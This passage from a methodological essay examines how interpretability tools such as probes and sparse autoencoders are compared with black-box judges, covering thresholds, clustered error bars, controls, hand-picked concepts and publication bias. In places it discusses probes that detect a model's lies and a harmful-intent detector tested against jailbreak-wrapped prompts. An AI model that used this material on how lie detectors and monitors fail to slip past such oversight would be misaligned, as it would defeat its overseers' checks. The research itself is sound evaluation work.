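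Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues do not appear to have responded publicly. Cooney and colleagues thank one of them, Bilal Chughtai, for discussions and feedback, but we can't infer from this whether he accepts the correction. The AUROCs in the 2025 paper don't depend on a threshold, so this error does not affect them. The error would matter in a comparison of detection rates, where the lenient threshold could have given the probe an advantage of more than 20 points over a correctly calibrated judge. Cooney and colleagues add that the 2025 paper warned that small changes, such as reading a different layer, could greatly alter the share of lies caught.

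### When the threshold fails but the ranking survives

A correctly calculated threshold can still fail under distribution shift. Suppose honest replies score between 0.1 and 0.3 and lies between 0.6 and 0.9, with the threshold at 0.5. If replies in a new setting all score 0.4 lower, the lies score between 0.2 and 0.5 and the honest replies below zero. Every lie still ranks above every honest reply, so the AUROC is 1.0, but the predictor catches no lies and its balanced accuracy is 0.5. If every score instead rose by 0.4 or more, the AUROC would still be 1.0, but the predictor would flag nearly every honest reply as a lie.

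The result was similar but less extreme when Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary Qwen model to hide the user's gender. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was at chance, but its AUROC was 0.68.

Part of the chain-of-thought judge's lead over the Apollo probe may come from the choice of thresholds. The probes' thresholds were set to flag 1% of replies in ordinary chats, while a reply counted as a lie for the judge if it was rated at least 8 out of 10, a cutoff chosen by rule of thumb. A threshold that allows very few false alarms usually misses many lies, and balanced accuracy penalizes a high miss rate as heavily as a high false-alarm rate. A fairer comparison would report AUROC and the share of lies each method catches at the same false-positive rate on the test's honest replies.

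If a threshold no longer works in a new setting, a company can often reset it using honest replies from that setting, which are much easier to collect than lies. This doesn't help if the ranking reverses, so that honest replies tend to be scored as more deceptive than lies. EleutherAI tested five linear probes and found that each ranked replies significantly in reverse on at least one unfamiliar dataset. Reversing the scores would fix the ranking, but the company would need labelled lies from the new setting to know that it should do this.

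### Paired and clustered comparisons

Suppose a probe forecasts 84% of 500 access requests correctly and a judge forecasts 80%. If the two had been tested on separate sets of 500 requests, the 95% interval around the probe's 4-point lead would be ±4.8 points, so chance could easily explain the lead.

Testing the probe and the judge on the same requests measures the lead more precisely, because requests that are easy or hard for both methods cancel out. Suppose only the probe is right on 30 requests, only the judge is right on 10, and they are both right or both wrong on the other 460. The standard error of the lead is the standard deviation of the difference on each request, divided by the square root of the number of requests. Here it is 1.25 points, which narrows the interval to ±2.5 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting such paired differences and their standard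 errors whenever a study compares several models.

This calculation assumes that the 500 results are independent. If they come from 50 requests, each reworded ten times, a predictor that handles one version well will probably handle the others well too. For groups of equal size,

true standard error = naive standard error × √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of rows per group and *ρ* is the correlation between differences in the same group. With ten rows per group and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 2.35 times as large. The interval grows from ±2.5 to ±5.8, and the 4-point lead is no longer convincing. Errors of this kind appear to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small.

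A difference that looks significant can disappear once the analysis accounts for clustering. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect*, compared ways of using AI to find bugs planted in code. Each method reviewed the same eight pieces of code three times. A method with two rounds of review found the bug in 22 of 24 runs, and a method with one round found it in 14. Treating the runs as independent gives a *p*-value of 0.017, which is significant by most journals' standards.

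But the two-round method did better on only five of the eight pieces of code and tied on the other three. If the methods were equally good, swapping their results on any piece of code would not change the expected difference. There are 256 ways to choose which results to swap, and 16 of them give a difference at least as large as the observed one, so the *p*-value is 16/256, or 0.0625. More runs on the same code would not have helped much. Kwon estimates that the study needed 12 to 25 pieces of code.

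AUROC has no simple score for each case, so researchers usually estimate its uncertainty by resampling. They draw problems from the test set at random with replacement, keep all the attempts at each one, and recalculate both predictors' AUROCs on the same draw. The spread of the differences over many draws gives a confidence interval for the difference in AUROC. Drawing individual attempts instead would treat ten attempts at one problem as ten independent pieces of evidence.

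### Training runs and multiple comparisons

Resampling the test set doesn't measure how much refitting the predictors would change the result, so *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* repeats the whole procedure on three partitions of the problems and includes the variation between them in its intervals. The value probe's average lead was 0.042, and it led in all three partitions. Counterfactual simulation had the same average AUROC, but the interval for its lead was ±0.043, so that lead is not significant.

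Running the same configuration on a different machine changed AUROCs in that study by up to 0.02. The noise may be smaller elsewhere, but EleutherAI's white-box entry scored only 0.019 higher than its judge, so that result would need repeated runs before anyone relied on it.

The chance of a false positive also grows with the number of comparisons. A study that compares five probes with a judge on four datasets makes 20 comparisons. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the study would have a 64% chance of finding at least one significant result at the 5% level. Holm's correction reduces this risk by requiring the smallest of *k* *p*-values to be below 0.05/*k*, the next below 0.05/(*k* − 1), and so on until one fails. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies such corrections to every comparison, including those a researcher might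 prefer not to report. Kwon made four comparisons, and none would have been significant after Holm's correction, even without the adjustment for clustering.

A nonsignificant result may only mean that the test was too small. Bulut also tested whether early signals from a model's run, including its activations, improved on a question-only baseline. AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85, with a 95% interval for the gain from −0.054 to +0.167. That interval is too wide to establish a benefit or rule out a large one. Researchers who claim that internal access adds nothing should state in advance the smallest gain that would matter and show that the whole interval falls below it.

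### Controls for spurious gains

An interval can't reveal a flaw that affects every run. For that, researchers can repeat the test with something important removed:

| Control | What changes | What it means if the score stays high |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The labels go to random cases before fitting | Test data have leaked into training, or the groups reveal the labels |
| Random numbers | Noise replaces the activations | The test procedure has a fault |
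| Random directions | The probe reads the same number of arbitrary directions | The learned directions are not special |
| Untrained network | The same text goes through a network with random weights | The signal does not depend on what the model learned |

A positive control is also useful. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested their probing procedure on a feature that contained the answer, as well as on random numbers and shuffled labels. If a procedure can't find a signal that is known to be present, its failure to find one in the activations is only weak evidence that there is none.

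Shuffled labels don't always produce an AUROC of 0.5. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026), which predicts facts about readers from their eye movements, shuffled the labels for correct and incorrect answers only among people who had read the same program. Easy programs still had mostly correct answers after the shuffle, so one measure that reveals which program was read averaged 0.71. A result of 0.75 with the real labels would look strong compared with 0.5 but is only 0.04 above the shuffled result. Shuffling across all the programs would have hidden this problem, because it would also have removed the differences in difficulty.

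The code study used random directions to check its value probe. This check tests whether a method found the right part of the activations, but not whether activations are needed at all.

Comparing against an untrained network comes closer to testing that. Its random weights still turn different words into different numbers, so a probe can often detect words such as "contractor" in its activations. If a probe on the trained access model does no better, there is no evidence that the probe uses anything the model learned. But beating the untrained network is a weak test, because random weights may scramble information that a text classifier or a judge could read directly from the request.

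## What goes wrong when concepts and datasets are hand-picked?

Error bars and control tests can show that a method is better on the concepts in a study, but not that it would be better on other concepts. A concept is any property that a predictor has to detect, such as a missing signature. Suppose an analyst browses the features of an SAE trained on the access model, finds one that is active on nearly every unsigned request, and builds a demonstration around it. The feature may well forecast refusals better than an ordinary probe, but the analyst chose this concept because the SAE had a clean feature for it. The company also needs forecasts for requests with expired accounts or disabled logs, and the SAE may have no good feature for either.

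### The five best of 100 concepts

Suppose SAE features and ordinary probes are equally good on average over 100 concepts. On each concept, the SAE's AUROC minus the probe's is an independent draw from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. The five largest of 100 such draws average about 2.02 standard deviations above the mean, so

average lead on the five best concepts = 2.02 × 0.05 ≈ 0.10

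A paper would report a large lead for the SAE if it tested only those five concepts, and an equally large deficit if it tested only the five worst.

Fresh test data would not reveal the problem, because the SAE may really have excellent features for the five concepts. If it does, its lead on them will recur in every replication, with tiny *p*-values. But it would be a mistake to expect the same lead on a sixth concept, where the expected lead is zero.

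Researchers can hand-pick concepts and datasets without meaning to. *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of annotated rap lyrics about interpretability research, describes how researchers start with an intuition about which features an SAE should find, then adjust the set-up and try again if those features don't appear.

### SAE probes on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on many concepts, using 113 yes-or-no classification datasets from earlier papers, public repositories and a sports database. The tasks include deciding whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence implies another, whether a message is spam, and which sport an athlete plays. The researchers had gathered the datasets for other purposes, discarded some, and kept several that they expected to be hard for probes.

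Most of the experiments used the activations of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. For an SAE probe, the researchers selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes, then fitted a linear classifier to them. The baselines were five kinds of classifier fitted to the raw activations, including a linear probe and a small neural network.

The main comparison measures what a user would gain by adding SAE probes to the methods they already have. For each dataset, the user picks the method with the best validation AUROC and records its test AUROC, first choosing from only the baselines and then from the baselines and SAE probes together. Suppose the best baseline scores 0.90 on the validation set and 0.89 on the test set, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. The user would switch to the SAE probe and lose 0.02 in test AUROC.

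This procedure needs validation data that resemble the test data. Where the two differed, the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with an ordinary linear probe.

| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Average result for SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 training examples | Baselines with and without SAE probes | Slight loss |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | The same | No meaningful gain |
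| Class imbalance | Positive cases from 5% to 95% of the data | The same | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against a linear probe | Worse |
| Covariate shift | Altered test inputs for eight datasets | One SAE probe against a linear probe | Worse |

In standard conditions, validation favoured an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets. Someone who wrote only about those 14 could have made SAEs look useful, but choosing the SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers acknowledge that adding several SAE probes at once creates more chances for a lucky validation score. With very few training examples, many methods also had perfect validation scores, and they broke these ties in favour of SAEs, which may have hidden a small gain. But SAE probes also did worse on average in direct comparisons with the baselines.

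One dataset in the shift experiment shows that a clean feature can be misleading. The task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the SAE had a feature that a language model described as mentions of living rooms or parlours. Its AUROC was 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French. The feature did not activate on the French phrase at all. Another of the probe's eight features, described as relating to scientific experiments and laboratory equipment, scored slightly higher on the French sentences, at 0.65.

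### Advantages that simpler methods reproduced

Kantamneni and colleagues list three earlier cases in which SAEs helped with a practical task: removing bias from a classifier, finding unwanted features in a model of human preferences, and stopping a model from writing a certain kind of code. Each study examined a single example in detail, and the care taken in choosing baselines varied.

In 2024, Bricken and colleagues found that SAE probes slightly beat ordinary probes on a dataset about biological weapons. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of their own datasets, and suggested that the weapons dataset may have been one of these exceptions. They could not check because they had no access to it.

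Kantamneni and colleagues also suspected that the baseline was weak. Bricken and colleagues had taken each SAE feature's highest value across all the tokens in a text, and done the same for each dimension of the raw activations. This suits SAE features but not raw activations, whose dimensions rarely correspond to single concepts. When Kantamneni and colleagues took the highest values of the SAE features and compared the result with last-token baselines, the SAE's share of wins rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they added a baseline that learns which tokens to emphasize.

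SAEs also revealed faults in two datasets, which at first seemed to be an advantage, but an ordinary linear probe revealed the same faults. One SAE feature was active on ungrammatical sentences in a grammar dataset, including some labelled as grammatical. Another was active on punctuation, which led the researchers to notice that the AI-written texts in a second dataset usually ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. The grammar feature alone still classified the mislabelled sentences more accurately than the linear probe did. The researchers also grant that SAEs are more convenient for this work, since websites already publish descriptions of their features.

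Detecting "living room" in a sentence doesn't require internal access, and these experiments compare internal-access methods only with each other, so they don't show whether that access is worth having.

### One layer for every concept

The choice of layer may have disadvantaged the SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 for every dataset because the baselines did best there. Suppose the access model represents a missing signature with one clean feature at layer 31, but at layer 20 it spreads the information over hundreds of features that are each weakly related to signatures. An ordinary probe at layer 20 can add up all the weak signals, while an SAE probe limited to 16 features loses most of them.

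This objection is fair in principle, but there are reasons to doubt that it would change the overall result. SAE probes with 128 features, which can combine many weak signals, didn't help either. A different layer would also improve the baselines on some datasets. Researchers could settle the question by using validation data to choose the layer separately for each method and dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues did not do this. They replicated the main results on Llama 3.1 8B, but again at the layer that was best for the baselines.

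### One concept, five datasets

Choosing a single dataset can be as misleading as choosing a single concept. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, 2025) studied whether a Gemma 2 model's activations reveal that a question can be answered. They fitted ordinary probes and searched for the best single SAE features on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages that don't always contain the answer. They then tested both on four other datasets.

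At layer 31, the best SAE features were about 80% accurate on SQuAD and the ordinary probe about 90%. On IDK, which has questions in a similar style, a few of the top SAE features matched the probe. Both did well on equations, where a problem is unanswerable if it contains an undefined variable. The SAE features did badly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. But on questions about the ages of named people, where the model has to recognize a celebrity, a few SAE features did fairly well and the probe did badly.

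A study using only SQuAD would therefore favour the probe, and one using only the celebrity data would favour the SAE, though both would be presented as studies of answerability. The same caution applies to negative results on one task, such as Google DeepMind's finding that SAE probes did worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful intent.

The layer also mattered. Both methods did considerably worse on the equations and the celebrities at layer 20. This is evidence that using a fixed layer can make a concept harder to detect, but not that it does so for SAEs in particular.

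Heindrich and colleagues also looked for features that worked on each of the other datasets. Even at layer 20, they found good ones for BoolQ, the equations and the celebrities, but the search on SQuAD had not selected them. Someone who searches the test data for a good feature and then presents it as an example therefore shows that the SAE "has" a feature for answerability, but not that a user could find it. Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did no better on the other datasets than the best single feature.

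### Convincing examples from random features

Papers often introduce an SAE feature by listing texts that activate it. If the texts share an obvious theme, readers naturally conclude that the SAE has found something meaningful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested this inference with partly random SAEs.

An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction and adds up the directions of the active features to rebuild the original activations. In one baseline the researchers fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder's weights at random values. In a third, they let each decoder direction move at most about 37 degrees from its random starting point during training. They trained the remaining parts normally.

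Korznikov and colleagues report that these baselines match trained SAEs on several standard tests. The table gives two of the scores for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best feature detects a concept, where 0.5 is chance level. The editing score measures whether changing the features can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others.

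| SAE | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Random decoder | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random encoder | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Saying that the random SAEs "match" the trained SAE is too strong. The baseline closest to the trained SAE in probing was far behind in editing, and the one that did best in editing was 0.06 behind in probing. Choosing the best baseline separately for each test makes the random SAEs look better than any one of them is. The trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, even with only three training runs per method.

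The third baseline could also learn more than its description suggests. Rotating a direction by 37 degrees can give it a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a direction unrelated to the original (1 means the two are identical). By comparison, two random directions in this model's activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

The random encoder is the strictest test of judging a feature by its examples, because the encoder determines which texts activate a feature. Training could change only the activation threshold of each of its features. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini describe 200 randomly chosen features from the texts that activated them most, and use each description to predict which of 100 texts would activate the feature. About 30% of the random encoder's features scored above 0.7 on this test. If that share holds for the whole dictionary of 73,728 features, about 22,000 of them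 have a reasonably accurate description, and a researcher could pick many convincing examples from those.

Trained SAEs still had a much higher mean score (0.90) than the random encoder. So the average over randomly chosen features provides information that a list of good examples does not.

A random encoder's features might be interpretable partly because the language model's activations are already well organized, so that even an arbitrary direction picks out related texts. However, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs trained on language models with random weights often get interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. A feature with a clear theme may therefore reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned.

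### Rules for sampling concepts

A study should first define the population of concepts its conclusion will apply to. For the access model, this could be every condition in the company's access policy. If the policy has 240 conditions, the researchers can choose 40 at random before anyone trains an SAE or looks at its features. *Pando* similarly draws its planted rules at random. If some conditions matter in far more requests than others, the researchers can give those a higher chance of selection or weight the results by how often each condition matters.

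Random sampling also lets researchers calculate how many concepts a study needs. With the standard deviation of 0.05 from the earlier example, 25 randomly drawn concepts give a 95% interval of about ±0.02 around the average lead, and 100 give about ±0.01. The same calculation does not work for five hand-picked concepts, because the interval would describe only concepts that someone would pick.

The collection used by Kantamneni and colleagues is large and varied, but it isn't a random sample of a defined population. Of the 113 datasets, 53 come from two earlier papers that used probes, and 21 of those concern common phrases such as "credit card" and "blood pressure". Concepts that ordinary probes detect easily may therefore be overrepresented. Many of the datasets also resemble one another, so together they provide less evidence than 113 independent datasets would.

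Researchers should report the result for every concept they drew, including those for which they found no usable feature, because dropping them would restore the original bias. They should also report the share of concepts on which each method wins. An average lead of 0.01 could mean the method leads by 0.01 on every concept, or by 0.10 on a tenth of them and not at all on the rest. In the second case, the method is useful only if a user can tell in advance which concepts those are. Researchers can test this as Kantamneni and colleagues did, by adding the method to a set of baselines and choosing among them all by validation score.

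### Concepts from a method's own labels

Taking the list of concepts from the SAE's own feature descriptions probably favours the SAE, because every concept on the list then has a feature that supposedly matches it. The descriptions are a convenient source because thousands of them already exist.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) used such a list in *AxBench* and got the opposite result. They drew 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, from published descriptions of SAE features. GPT-4o-mini wrote passages that contained each concept, and each method had to distinguish these from passages without it. Some of the passages without the concept were deliberately made difficult by using a related word in a different sense. Methods that needed training received 144 labelled passages per concept. The AUROCs are averages over the four layers.

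| Method | Access | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | Internal | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | Internal | 0.940 |
| Prompted LLM judge | Black-box | 0.929 |
| SAE feature chosen using the labelled passages | Internal | 0.917 |
| Word-count classifier | Black-box | 0.914 |
| SAE feature whose description supplied the concept | Internal | 0.695 |

The descriptions seem to be a large part of the problem. When Wu and colleagues ignored them and chose whichever feature best separated the labelled passages, the SAE's score rose by 0.222, which closed 90% of its gap to the best method. They attribute the SAEs' poor performance at least partly to the limits of automatic descriptions. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the feature that best identified places in Italy, with an AUROC of 0.989, had been described as representing the names of researchers and scientific authors.

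Methods fitted to the labelled passages may have improved partly by learning to recognize the writer, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages with the concept and Gemma wrote all the training passages without it. The difficult passages limit this advantage, because GPT-4o-mini wrote those too. But Wu and colleagues note that their word-count classifier exploits statistical quirks of machine-written text, and the same quirks could have helped every method that used the labels.

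A list drawn from a method's own labels can help or hurt that method, and nobody can tell in advance which will happen. It also changes what the study measures. According to Wu and colleagues, the descriptions lean towards particular words and miss more abstract concepts. This probably helps explain why a word-count classifier came within 0.03 of the best internal-access method. The ranking could be quite different on concepts such as "the request would violate company policy".

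A reply to *AxBench* shows why taking concepts from an outside source isn't enough. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, took theirs from the tags on Stack Exchange posts. They found that SAE features steered a model's output much better than *AxBench* had reported. But they kept only the 50 best-matched pairs of feature and tag, after removing rare tags and features with little effect on the output. This is good evidence that an SAE contains some features that steer well, but it doesn't show how likely the SAE is to have a feature for a particular tag that a user needs. Prompting the model to include the concept also worked better on the selected tags than on randomly chosen feature descriptions, so some of the SAE's improvement may have come from easier concepts.

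## How does publication bias distort the record?

Publication bias occurs when a study's result affects whether it gets published. It can make the literature misleading even when researchers sample concepts at random, tune the interpretability method and the baseline equally, and report honest error bars.

Suppose 100 research groups each compare a probe with an LLM judge. The probe is truly 1 percentage point more accurate, and each group measures its lead with a standard error of 2 points. Only significant leads for the probe get published.

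At the usual 5% level, a significant lead has to exceed 1.96 × 2 = 3.92 points. That is (3.92 − 1)/2 = 1.46 standard errors above the true lead, and chance pushes an estimate that high in 7.2% of studies. About seven groups therefore publish, and the leads they report average

1 + 2 × φ(1.46)/0.072 ≈ 4.8 points

where φ(1.46), about 0.137, is the height of the standard bell curve at 1.46. A reader would find seven significant results that roughly agree on a lead of 5 points, and nothing that contradicts them. No group did anything wrong. As *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) points out, this upward bias doesn't require flawed statistics or experiments.

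The published average is also nearly the same whatever the truth is:

| True lead of the probe | Share of studies published | Average published lead |
|---|---|---|
| −1 point | 0.7% | 4.6 points |
| 0 | 2.5% | 4.7 points |
| 1 point | 7.2% | 4.8 points |
| 3 points | 32% | 5.2 points |

The share of studies that get published varies a great deal, and readers can't see it. Larger tests reduce the distortion even if the selection continues. With 16 times as many independent cases, the standard error falls to 0.5 points. If the true lead is 1 point, about 52% of studies would then be significant, and those studies would report an average lead of 1.4 points.

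### Does this happen in interpretability?

Kantamneni and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there were "surprisingly few negative results" on whether SAEs help with practical tasks. They knew of only two studies with such results. One found that SAE features were worse than single neurons at separating facts about places, and the other found that SAEs were less effective than simpler methods at removing knowledge about biological weapons from a model.

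This is weak evidence of publication bias, because the same paper cites only five positive results. Five successes and two failures could simply mean few people had run such tests. Most earlier work had instead scored SAEs on proxies, such as how accurately they reconstruct activations.

Later surveys don't settle the question. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) classified 138 SAE studies by design and use, but did not count how many had results favouring SAEs. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, and found that the main contribution of 77% was a new method. Researchers who invent a method have an obvious reason to want it to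 win, but that doesn't show that any of them withheld unfavourable results.

The closest thing to a direct count comes from genomics. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position: Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers that applied interpretability methods to biological data. The model's output agreed with a manual check of 100 papers 98% of the time. About 86% of the papers used a single method, and nearly half judged the results by eye. Most presented one to three cases in which the explanation matched known biology and typically didn't say whether the researchers had looked at other cases.

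Zhou and colleagues tested five interpretability methods on models that predict where certain proteins bind to DNA. For two of the five proteins, the regions the methods marked as important hardly ever overlapped the real binding sites, yet it was easy to find examples that made the methods look good. This is evidence of selection within papers, but it doesn't measure how many whole studies are missing. Few of these papers have much to do with language models or black-box baselines.

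Reviews in neighbouring fields found that most papers report their own method beating the alternatives. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews 69 studies that each propose a variant of SMOTE, a technique that creates artificial examples of rare cases. In 68 of them, the new variant came out best overall. These results can't all be right, because a variant that wins in one study ranks below the new proposal in later studies that include it. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) describes a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 papers that used machine learning to solve equations about fluids. Of these papers, 93% claimed to beat traditional methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines.

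Publication bias is so common that it probably affects interpretability too, but there is little direct evidence. Nobody seems to have counted how many comparisons between internal-access methods and black-box baselines researchers ran but never published, so we can't estimate how much the bias inflates the published leads.

### The Google DeepMind result

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind posted *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks* on an online forum. They described it as a list of research snippets that they "didn't consider a good fit for turning into a paper".

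The team had invested heavily in SAEs and wanted to know whether they were useful for any task that could be described without mentioning interpretability. It chose detecting harmful intent in user prompts, including under distribution shift, because it expected a probe limited to a few meaningful SAE features to be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

The training data combined harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset with harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. For the shifted test, the researchers used a different set of harmful requests, harmless prompts that sound toxic, and internal chat data. They also disguised many of the prompts:

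- Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, which is text meant to make a model comply. Four jailbreaks appeared in training, and two others only in the shifted test.
- Some harmful-looking texts came with an instruction that made the request innocent. In training, the user might ask only how many words the text contained. In the shifted test, the user asked for the text in capitals or for synonyms of its key words.

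There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 shifted ones. The model was Gemma 2 9B, and most probes read layer 20.

An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted data. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes that combined about 5 to 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on the shifted ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

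The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations to test whether the SAE was losing relevant information. These probes scored 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe on familiar test data, but 0.048 lower on the shifted data. Training the SAE further on chat data reduced the drop on shifted data to 0.039 and closed about half of the gap between the SAE probes and the ordinary probe.

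The SAEs were at a disadvantage in this test for two reasons. The linear probe scored 0.999, which left an SAE probe almost no room to do better. The researchers had also used SAE features to clean the data. One of the features that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. Removing this clue probably helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have relied on it. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults without SAEs.

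The team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority in favour of other work, such as comparing models before and after fine-tuning. They said their own probing results were not enough to justify this, but similar failures by other groups had also persuaded them. They kept SAEs as a tool for exploring unexplained behaviour, and speculated that the field had somewhat overinvested in SAEs.

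### One narrow task

The post drew several objections. One commenter called the test unfair because it started with a human definition of harmful intent and looked for that in the model. If the model uses a slightly different concept, an SAE that found it would lose to a probe fitted to the human labels. The commenter suggested predicting what the model would do instead, such as whether it would refuse after reading part of a prompt. This is a good suggestion because a faithful account of the model's own concepts should help most when predicting the model's own behaviour.

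The researchers accepted that a single task is weak evidence for or against SAEs, because a failure may only mean that the task suits them badly and a success may be cherry-picked.

Others argued that SAEs are more useful for discovery than for detection. An ordinary probe needs labelled examples, so it can't find a problem that nobody has thought of. Sam Marks, who had worked on an earlier SAE method, saw more value in cases where the problem is known but no available data isolate it. That method had removed a classifier's reliance on gender without gender labels. Marks conceded that deleting certain words from the input also worked well on that task.

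Lamsiyah and colleagues make a similar distinction. They advise starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known. They find SAEs more compelling when a reusable list of features helps with discovery or with many questions at once.

The DeepMind result is good evidence against using these SAEs to detect a known, labelled property, but weak evidence about discovery. Discovery needs a baseline too. Another participant in the discussion doubted that SAEs suggest better hypotheses than black-box techniques, which don't require training an SAE first. The DeepMind experiment doesn't answer that question because it compared two methods that use model internals and had no LLM judge.

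### Selection before submission

A lot of selection happens before papers reach reviewers. One *Pando* author has described being easily fooled while developing the benchmark. Several times, the author adjusted the prompts for an interpretability tool until it seemed to work on a few examples, then found that they had been fixating on the positive part of the output or that the result wasn't statistically significant. A less careful researcher could have stopped at one of these apparent successes and written it up.

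Suppose each of the 100 groups tries its probe on up to five tasks, stopping at the first significant lead. If the true lead is again 1 point on every task, each group has a 1 − 0.928⁵, or about 31%, chance of finding a significant lead. About 31 groups then publish instead of seven, and they still report an average lead of 4.8 points. The record looks much stronger, although the probe is no better. Publishing every submitted paper would not help, because the failed attempts never became papers.

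Some results are published but easy to miss. A commenter on the DeepMind post recalled a 2023 project that found linear probes worked well for classification but poorly for steering a model, while a simple difference between class averages worked well for both. These results appeared only as one figure in a much longer paper, and the commenter thought in hindsight that they should have been a separate paper.

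The missing results may matter more as AI systems take on more research. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that publication bias becomes part of those systems' training data. An AI agent choosing between a probe and a judge could rely on the inflated lead in published results and repeat that mistake in many laboratories at once.

### When failure becomes publishable

Negative results about SAEs are no longer hard to publish. The paper by Kantamneni and colleagues appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and the forum's editors promoted the DeepMind post partly because it reported negative results. This creates the opposite risk, because a researcher who expects a failure to attract interest has little reason to keep improving the failing method.

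Suppose the probe would beat the baseline by 1 point if someone tuned it well, but its default settings lower its score by 6 points. It would then trail by 5 points, and 71% of studies with a standard error of 2 points would find a significant loss. With good tuning, fewer than 1% would. A failure like this replicates well because other researchers can use the same default settings.

Larger probes later reversed some lie-detection results of this kind, but the SAE results are harder to dismiss. The DeepMind researchers suspected that their SAEs had been trained on too little chat data, so they retrained some from scratch and fine-tuned others before accepting the result. Kantamneni and colleagues tried more kinds of classifier for the baselines than for the SAE probes, but they also tried SAEs of three sizes, so the SAE probes also had several chances to perform well.

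Publishing striking results in both directions doesn't remove the bias either. In the original example, if significant losses for the probe are published along with significant wins, the published average falls only from 4.8 points to about 4.0, because losses that large are rare when the true lead is 1 point. Most of the missing studies are in the other 92%, which found no clear difference.

### Remedies and their adoption

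With preregistration, researchers publicly record their hypothesis, data and analysis before they see the results. Readers can then tell a planned test from a lucky find, and can notice if a registered study never appears. The practice seems to be rare in machine learning. Of the 69 SMOTE studies, only one had a registered protocol, and it was also the only one to find no advantage over simple baselines, though a single case proves nothing. When an experiment takes only an afternoon, a researcher can also easily cheat by running it first and registering it later. A registered plan to test a model that hasn't been released yet would be more convincing.

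In a registered report, reviewers assess the question and the plan before anyone collects data, and the decision to publish rests mainly on those, as *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) explains. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites a comparison in psychology by Scheel and colleagues, in which 96% of 152 standard papers reported positive results but only 44% of 71 registered reports did. Some of the difference may come from researchers choosing this format for ideas they doubt, but the gap is very large. In AI research, the main drawback is delay, since the model to be studied may be out of date by the time reviewers approve the plan.

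Results-blind review avoids most of that delay. The researchers finish the study, but reviewers first see only the question and methods. This stops reviewers from favouring studies with winning results, but it doesn't address the failed attempts that researchers never submit.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, propose a prestigious place to publish corrections of earlier papers. They describe a researcher who found that a new training algorithm had beaten a standard one only because its inventors had tuned the standard one badly. The researcher thought the field wouldn't value a paper on this, so he or she posted the finding only on social media. Under the proposal, independent experts would review such critiques, and the criticized authors could take part in the review.

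This would help correct inflated leads already in print. It would not reveal unpublished studies, and it could reward dramatic refutations as conferences now reward dramatic successes. Reviewers would need to check that a critic had tuned the criticized method properly.

NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, has adopted something similar. For 2026, it lets authors submit papers to its main track under the heading "Negative Results" but requires them to be highly significant and original (NeurIPS, 2026). The two examples it gives are a proof that several definitions of fairness conflict and a famous challenge to theories of why neural networks generalize. A careful study that finds no clear difference between a probe and a judge would probably have trouble meeting that standard.

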